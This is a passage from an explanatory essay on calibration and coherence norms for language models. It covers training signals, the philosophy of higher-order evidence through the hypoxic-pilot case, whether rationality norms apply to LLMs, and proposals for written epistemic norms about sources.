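The two contracts on the claim cancel out, and the model has lost $10. A penalty for such losses would train a model to update coherently, but it is unclear from the abstract whether any of the four patterns involves bets over time. Training on a few patterns is also unlikely to remove every contradiction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* points out that full coherence is NP-hard, meaning no known method achieves it efficiently in all cases, so any limited reasoner can be coherent only up to some level of complexity.

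### What each kind of training would ideally produce

The 60%/40% clue about H, which justifies a credence of 0.6, shows how much the training signals differ. If training worked perfectly on cases with the clue, it would produce the following:

| Training signal | Preferred answer with the clue | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | H | Any, because it has no effect on the reward |
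| Correct answers as examples | H | 0.6 (token probability) |
| A Bayesian's best guesses as examples | H | 1 (token probability) |
| Reward for correctness with a Brier term | H | 0.6 (stated) |
| Penalty for sure losses only | Either | Any, if the credences in H and its negation sum to 1 |

A confidence of 0.6 matches both the frequency and the Bayesian posterior, so training with a proper score can in principle bring a model to both norms. In the experiments, training fell short of this. Models learned less from the correct flight choices than from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, and the Brier term helped less on unfamiliar questions.

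A developer could also train a model on a Bayesian program's probabilities instead of its best guesses. In the flight example, the training targets would be 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 every time, which would remove the noise without teaching overconfidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest this kind of supervision for future work. But it requires a task in which someone can calculate the correct posterior, and nobody can do that for most real evidence. Where the likelihoods are unknown, a developer could combine a Brier term, which requires only the outcomes, with a penalty for sure losses, which doesn't require even those.

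## A reasoner that knows it weighs evidence badly

The training methods tried so far reduce a model's errors in weighing evidence but don't remove them. A model, or someone who uses it, may therefore learn that its judgement is unreliable. This is itself evidence, and the two norms seem to differ on how to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. First-order evidence, such as a test result, bears directly on the question.

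### A pilot short of oxygen

In a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, a pilot flying to Hawaii calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to get there. Ground control then warns her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that often impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. In a similar case from David Christensen, someone solves a logic puzzle and then hears that his coffee contained a drug that impairs reasoning. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* retells both cases with a success rate of 50% for people in that state.

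At 50%, several rival answers agree, so other numbers are more useful here. Suppose the pilot's instruments, correctly read, support "enough fuel" to degree 0.95, and pilots in her state are right 65% of the time. The two figures fit together if such pilots read their evidence the right way round two thirds of the time. Take 600 flights on which one of them concludes that there is enough fuel, with equally strong evidence on every flight:

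| How the pilot read the evidence | Flights | Flights with enough fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 400 | 380 |
| The wrong way round | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | 390 |

The pilot in the story read her evidence correctly, but she can't tell from the cockpit that she did. A credence of 0.95 fits the first row, and 0.65 fits the total.

### Matching credence to reliability

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own conclusions like the readings of an instrument. He considers, but does not defend, the rule that someone who concludes P should give P a credence equal to the reliability they expected of themselves beforehand. Under this rule, the pilot's credence would be 0.65.

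Schoenfield (2015) points out in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that the rule needs a second principle. An overconfident pilot could accept that people in thin air are often wrong, then add: "But I've done the calculation, there is enough fuel, and that's what I concluded, so this must be one of the times I'm right." The second principle, which Schoenfield calls Independence, blocks this reply because it requires the pilot to estimate her reliability without relying on that calculation.

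The main objection to White's rule is that it makes rationality too easy. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe an anaesthetist who correctly concludes from a patient's data that dose B is right, and a colleague who misreads the same data and chooses dose A. Both then learn that they have eaten mushrooms that reduce doctors' reliability to 60%. If each gives their own choice a credence of 0.6, the rule counts them as equally rational, although one of them misread the evidence. Schoenfield describes someone with an excellent record of reasoning about coins who sees 100 heads in a row and decides that tails is due. The rule makes this person's high confidence in tails rational because of their good record.

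One could weaken the rule so that matching credence to reliability is necessary for rationality but not sufficient. The weaker rule might then leave a pilot who had misread her evidence with no rational credence. Schoenfield shows how odd this would be when the pilot's evidence settles whether she has enough fuel. It would be rational for her to lower her credence and turn back only if she had correctly judged that she had enough fuel to go on.

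Sliwa and Horowitz propose a rule called Evidential Calibration. The reliability figure still sets the size of the credence, but the credence goes to the answer the evidence actually favours. A pilot who read her evidence correctly should give "enough fuel" a credence of 0.65, and one who misread it should give it 0.35. By this rule, the anaesthetist's colleague is no longer fully rational.

The table compares the rules over the 600 flights, assuming that every pilot's credence fits the rule exactly.

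| Rule | Credence in "enough", evidence read correctly | Credence in "enough", evidence misread | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| White's rule | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Evidential Calibration | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Follow what the evidence supports | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two rules score best, but no pilot can apply them deliberately, because they assign different credences to pilots who can't tell which case they are in. A hypoxic pilot who tries to follow what the evidence supports will give her conclusion a credence of 0.95 whether or not she misread the instruments, so she gets the score in the first row. Of the rules she can carry out, White's is the best.

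The table also illustrates White's complaint about any compromise of this kind. If the evidence can determine which answer gets the credence, he asks, why shouldn't it determine the size of the credence too? Evidential Calibration scores worse than following the evidence. It is also badly calibrated in the frequency sense, because the answers it gives 0.65 are right 95% of the time.

Schoenfield raises a further problem with correcting what the evidence supports instead of one's own judgement. Suppose a mother gives her child a 0.8 chance of winning a dance competition, then learns that her confidence in her children is always 0.2 too high. She can infer that her evidence supports 0.6. But if she followed a rule of going 0.2 below what the evidence supports, she would end up at 0.4, correcting the same mistake twice.

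### Following the evidence anyway

Some philosophers hold that the pilot should stay at 0.95. In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued that a person who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep the resulting belief even when an equally capable person disagrees. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, questions whether warnings like the one from ground control can make a belief unjustified at all. She argues that a theory that allows this needs one set of rules for weighing evidence and another for responding to signs that one has applied the first set badly. The pilot then faces a dilemma, because the first set supports 0.95 and the second supports 0.65. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, summarises her as arguing that such a theory seems to have no satisfactory way to avoid these dilemmas, but he argues that they can be avoided.

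A pilot could also accept both kinds of evidence, giving "enough fuel" a credence of 0.95 but "my evidence supports that" only two chances in three. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this combination lets people credit themselves with a good record they haven't checked. Suppose the pilot makes 20 such calculations, all correct, and gives each conclusion 0.95. By her own credences, she should expect about 19 of them to be right, although pilots in her state average 13. She could then conclude that the altitude hasn't affected her, without measuring the fuel left after any landing.

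A language model that grades its own answers could make the same mistake. When Matta and colleagues had a model rate its own replies, it rated almost all of them as nearly certain, including replies that contradicted each other. A track record compiled from such ratings would look excellent but would not be a useful measure of the model's reliability.

Evidential Calibration prevents this, because the pilot's credences would lead her to expect 13 successes. But it leaves a smaller tension. At 0.65, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the rational credence is 0.65 and a one-third chance that it is 0.35. Its expected value is therefore 0.55, which is lower than her own credence. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this as a consequence of allowing rational doubt about what one's evidence supports.

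Schoenfield avoids the problem by distinguishing principles about rational belief from principles of reasoning. A principle about rational belief specifies what a body of evidence supports, and an outsider can use it to evaluate the pilot. A principle of reasoning specifies what the pilot should do next, starting from the conclusion she has reached. If White's rule is a principle of reasoning, it no longer implies that the doctor who misread the data was rational. It specifies how both doctors should proceed, given that neither can reliably recheck their reasoning.

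This fits the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table, but it seems right to me only if the pilot has no better way to check the calculation. If she can ask ground control to redo it, she should do that before settling for 0.65.

### How a Bayesian can reach 0.65

The probability norm appears to favour a confidence of 0.95. A shortage of oxygen in the cockpit is not evidence about the fuel in the tanks, so a pilot who has already conditionalized on her instruments should not change her confidence when the warning arrives. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* argues that if the pilot ought to drop to 0.65, she ought to violate conditionalization, and so give up the plan with the best expected accuracy.

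The conflict disappears if the pilot instead conditionalizes on the fact that a person in her state concluded "enough fuel". That fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 2.7 decibans, which raises her probability of having enough fuel from 0.5 to 0.65. She gets the same number by averaging over the two ways she may have read her instruments: 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.65. BayesPath's program treated its slide reader in much the same way.

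Sherrilyn Roush derived a general rule for updating a credence on evidence about one's own reliability. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) uses Jeffrey conditioning to extend the rule to cases where that evidence is uncertain. Suppose the pilot's credence should be 0.65 if the air is thin enough to affect her and 0.95 if it isn't. If she is only 80% sure that the air is that thin, her credence should be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.71.

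Treating the conclusion as evidence also takes the base rate into account. Suppose nine flights in ten carry enough fuel, and hypoxic pilots are right 65% of the time whether or not there is enough. The prior is 9.5 decibans, a pilot's conclusion that there is enough adds 2.7, and the posterior probability is 0.94. A pilot who adopted a credence of 0.65 because "people like me are right 65% of the time" would neglect the base rate. White's rule avoids this mistake only if reliability means the share of "enough fuel" conclusions that are correct, which is 94% here.

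In the original example, a credence of 0.65 is coherent for ground control, which hears only the pilot's conclusion. The pilot has also seen the instruments, and she can reach 0.65 only by setting aside what they show. If her conclusion follows from arithmetic, probabilism also rules out a credence of one third that a correct sum comes out differently, because there is no possibility in which it does. A reasoner that can miscalculate, and allows for it, therefore falls short of the full probability norm.

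### Which record to use

The pilot belongs to many groups with different success rates. Suppose hypoxic pilots are right 65% of the time, hypoxic pilots with 20 years' experience are right 80% of the time, and that experienced group is right 90% of the time on short calculations. Each figure is accurate for a group she belongs to. A narrower group resembles her more closely, but usually has fewer recorded cases.

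The two positions agree if the group is narrow enough. Among pilots who saw exactly her readings and concluded "enough fuel", 95% have enough, with or without hypoxia, because that is how strongly those readings support the conclusion. Matching credence to that group's record is therefore the same as following the evidence. Independence rules out narrowing the group this far, but Schoenfield leaves open how much of the reasoning one has to set aside.

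Some reasoners have no track record. Sliwa and Horowitz describe three possible starting points for them: assume one's reasoning is unreliable, take no view, or assume it is reliable until there is evidence against it. They choose the last, because the other two quickly lead to scepticism about everything. An odd result of this choice is that a person who has never been tested may be as confident as one with a long and perfect record.

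A Bayesian can estimate reliability here, but the estimate comes from the prior. Someone who considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely expects to be right 50% of the time, and someone who considers every reliability from 0.5 to 1 equally likely expects 75%. After getting 13 of 20 answers right, the first would expect 64% and the second 66%. Even a short record, if it comes from the right group, matters more than the choice between these priors.

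### What a language model can know about its errors

Language models seldom have such a record. In most of the experiments, the model answered each question separately and never learned whether it was right. Its developers may have thousands of scored answers, but the model has no access to them during a conversation unless someone puts the results in the prompt.

Giving the model a single figure for its accuracy would not solve the problem, because accuracy depends on which group of questions is measured. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time when given a sound worked solution and 2% of the time when given a false one. If half the solutions in a test were false, its overall accuracy would be about 49%, which is a poor guide to either kind of question. A model that could spot some of the false solutions would do better to use that ability than to assign every answer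 a probability of 0.49.

Training with a Brier term can be understood as building a track record into the model. Damani and colleagues' model learned how often it was right on the kind of question it practised. Its calibration was much worse on other collections of questions, as one would expect if it applied its record on the practice questions to questions of a different kind.

Sliwa and Horowitz acknowledge that their rule ignores the strength of the first-order evidence. If a reasoner's expected reliability is 0.65, the rule sets its credence at 0.65 whether the evidence supports 0.70 or 0.99. They doubt that stronger evidence should always leave a higher credence after a warning about reliability, since a long mathematical proof gives conclusive support and is still easy to get wrong. For a model with many scored answers, this can be tested. If its answers at 0.99 are right 80% of the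 time and its answers at 0.70 are right 60% of the time, a developer can lower 0.99 to 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.60, which preserves the information that the first group is more reliable. The correction that Igoe and colleagues applied to forecasts about biology preserved the models' rankings in this way.

A language model can present the same problem as the mother at the dance competition. A developer might tell a model in its prompt that it is usually overconfident, then run its answers through a correction fitted to its earlier, uncorrected answers. If the model has already lowered its confidence in response to the prompt, the correction will make the answers underconfident. The developer has to fit the correction to answers given under the same prompt.

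Doubt about all of one's reasoning is harder to handle. Suppose the pilot has reached a credence of 0.65, then learns that her reasoning about her own reliability is also correct only 65% of the time. On one simple calculation, her credence falls to 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545, and another round of the same doubt lowers it to 0.51. Sliwa and Horowitz regard such cases as an open puzzle for every account that gives weight to higher-order evidence, and suggest that there may be no rational answer. A separate program with outside data can stop the regress, because the model's faults do not affect the program's arithmetic.

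### Whether the norms apply to language models

All this assumes that a language model can be irrational. A toaster isn't irrational, because no norm of rationality applies to it. *Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three colleagues, concludes that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs, so the models' contradictions are not irrational. Their argument starts from what makes something a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, unlike a false imagined scene. A base model's internal states are instead judged by how well they help predict text. Even if those states include a mostly accurate picture of the world, an inaccurate picture would do the job better if it predicted the training text better.

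Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, representing the truth becomes part of the function of its internal states, and those states can count as beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truthfulness, or a suitable connection to a camera, could have the same effect. Once a model's states have this function, the accuracy argument for Probabilism applies to it as it does to people.

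The argument also depends on the model having credences, which Hofweber and colleagues define from token probabilities. They ask the model whether P is true, add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, and divide by the total for replies that agree or disagree. If agreeing replies have a total probability of 0.60, disagreeing replies 0.15, and evasions 0.25, the model's credence in P is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The definition does not require the credences in P and its negation to sum to 1, so a model can have credences and still be incoherent. The definition does not work for a model that has learned to lie.

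Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Training on questions with checkable answers avoids this problem, but the usual training of reasoning models rewards only the final answer. This sets truth as the standard for the answer but sets no standard for the stated confidence. By the same reasoning about purpose, adding a Brier term to the reward sets one, because the term scores the stated confidence against whether the answer was correct.

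The calibration results also fit this division poorly. Calibration evidently does not require a system that aims at truth, since base models that answer immediately are often well calibrated even though, on this account, they have no beliefs. Models with further training, to which the norms may apply, are often less well calibrated.

Even when the norms apply to a model, its contradictions are hard to interpret. The model has learned to reproduce text that contradicts itself, and later training rewards it for being truthful. An inconsistent answer may therefore mean that the model is incoherent, or that it has accurately learned inconsistent text. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose training a model from scratch on data whose consistency is known. They report that when they did this, the model's probabilities tracked the amount of inconsistency in its data.

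### Evidence in the prompt

Hofweber and colleagues did not think that conditionalization, the other half of the probability norm, applied to the language models of 2024. They argue that people get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and that it was unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Developers could change a model's beliefs by training or editing it, but the model would not be responding to reasons.

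An obvious reply is that the prompt supplies evidence. A model that reads a patient's test result has learned something from another party, which is one of the two ways of learning that Hofweber and colleagues allow for people. Reading the result changes the model's internal activity and its answers for the rest of the conversation, though not its parameters.

An experimenter who measures a model's probabilities with and without a test result in separate runs is merely looking up two values from one fixed set of conditional probabilities, so one could object that the model never updates. That description fits a long conversation less well, because the same run continues from the earlier answer to the later one. And a person who planned how to respond to every possible test result would still be learning when the result came in.

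A more serious doubt is whether the model treats the text as evidence about the world or just as text to continue. Varying the source's reliability can test this, because it should change how much evidence counts but may not change the effect of a mere cue. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, small models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt gave its source an accuracy of zero, so for those models the suggestion worked largely as a cue. In Shao and colleagues' game, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted reports almost exactly as the stated error rates and dependence required, which is hard to describe without calling the reports evidence.

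The reply therefore succeeds for some models and tasks. It is strongest for agents that run experiments and read the results, because that text comes from a measurement rather than someone's assertion. Prompts that mix facts with instructions, role play and suppositions weaken it most, because the model may be answering within a story it has no reason to believe. The norm applies only within a conversation, since a model without a memory starts the next one from its old credences.

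Even if the reply fails, the two norms keep much of their practical interest. Anyone who relies on a thermometer that reads four degrees low needs to know about the error, even though the thermometer isn't irrational. If a doctor adopts a model's probability as her own, the norms apply to her credence, and a badly calibrated model will mislead her whether or not it believes anything.

### What an unreachable norm is good for

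No limited reasoner can be fully coherent about everything. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that the norm of coherence still has a point, because irrationality comes in degrees and coming closer to the ideal can bring more of its benefits.

A reasoner that cannot eliminate its incoherence still has a reason to reduce it. In the earlier example, a person had credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, so a bettor could take a sure $5 from them on $100 bets. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.7375 and 0.2875, cuts the sure loss to $2.50. It also achieves three quarters of the improvement in squared error that the full correction would bring, whether or not the proposition is true.

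This works because both credences move straight towards the coherent pair. Correcting only one fault can make a reasoner less accurate. Suppose a doctor at the clinic starts from a prior of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.02, and also counts every test result at half its weight. After a positive result, the two mistakes nearly cancel, and the doctor reaches 0.33, close to the correct 0.29. If someone teaches the doctor to count the result in full but leaves the prior alone, the doctor conditionalizes perfectly but reaches 0.69, which is much further from the correct answer.

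A measure of distance also needs a stated target. The target could be the nearest coherent credences, the posterior implied by a model's own likelihoods, or the observed frequencies, and a model can move closer to one while moving away from another. The repair moved the doctor's credence closer to the posterior implied by the doctor's own likelihoods but further from the observed frequencies.

### Written norms for evidence and sources

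A norm can also guide behaviour directly. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes that AI systems should have explicit, contestable norms about evidence, sources and uncertainty, comparable to the written principles that some developers already use for ethical behaviour. The proposal applies even if the systems have no beliefs, because how they evaluate claims and express confidence still affects people.

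Loi is motivated by evidence that models rate an argument's strength differently depending on whose name is attached to it. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average rating of 0.359 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when the prompt attributed the same text to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.742 with CODEPINK's name and 0.721 with College Republicans'. A general preference for one group would have produced a similar gap on both texts. Loi suggests that the ratings were influenced by how well the argument fit the group named, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

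He doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it, but most claims that people bring to a model are testimony, and the source of testimony matters. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax is different evidence from an environmental group's, because the institute may suffer for making it.

Likelihood ratios make this exact. Suppose the institute would publish such a report 20% of the time if the tax works and 1% of the time if it doesn't, while the environmental group would publish one 90% of the time if the tax works and 45% if it doesn't. The institute's report then provides 13 decibans of evidence that the tax works, and the group's provides 3. If there is also a 10% chance, whether or not the tax works, that someone forges a report in the institute's name, the institute's likelihood ratio falls from 20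 to about 2.7, or 4.4 decibans. The quality of the report's reasoning is the same throughout. Loi therefore wants systems to assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the attribution is genuine.

Calibration is one of his eight principles, alongside others such as transparency about reasons and openness to challenge. He describes it as expressing appropriate confidence, without overstating certainty or hedging too much. This is looser than either norm because it doesn't specify a frequency that confidence must match or a rule for how much to update. Loi intends the principles to govern procedure, and accepts that two systems following them could reach different judgements. A system could therefore state its reasons clearly, separate the three assessments, and still give the institute's report a weight of 1 deciban instead of 13. Detecting that error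 would require known rates or a record of outcomes.

Written norms that are too simple can also do harm. Shao and colleagues instructed models to count each source only once, and this harmed the models that already weighted the reports correctly.
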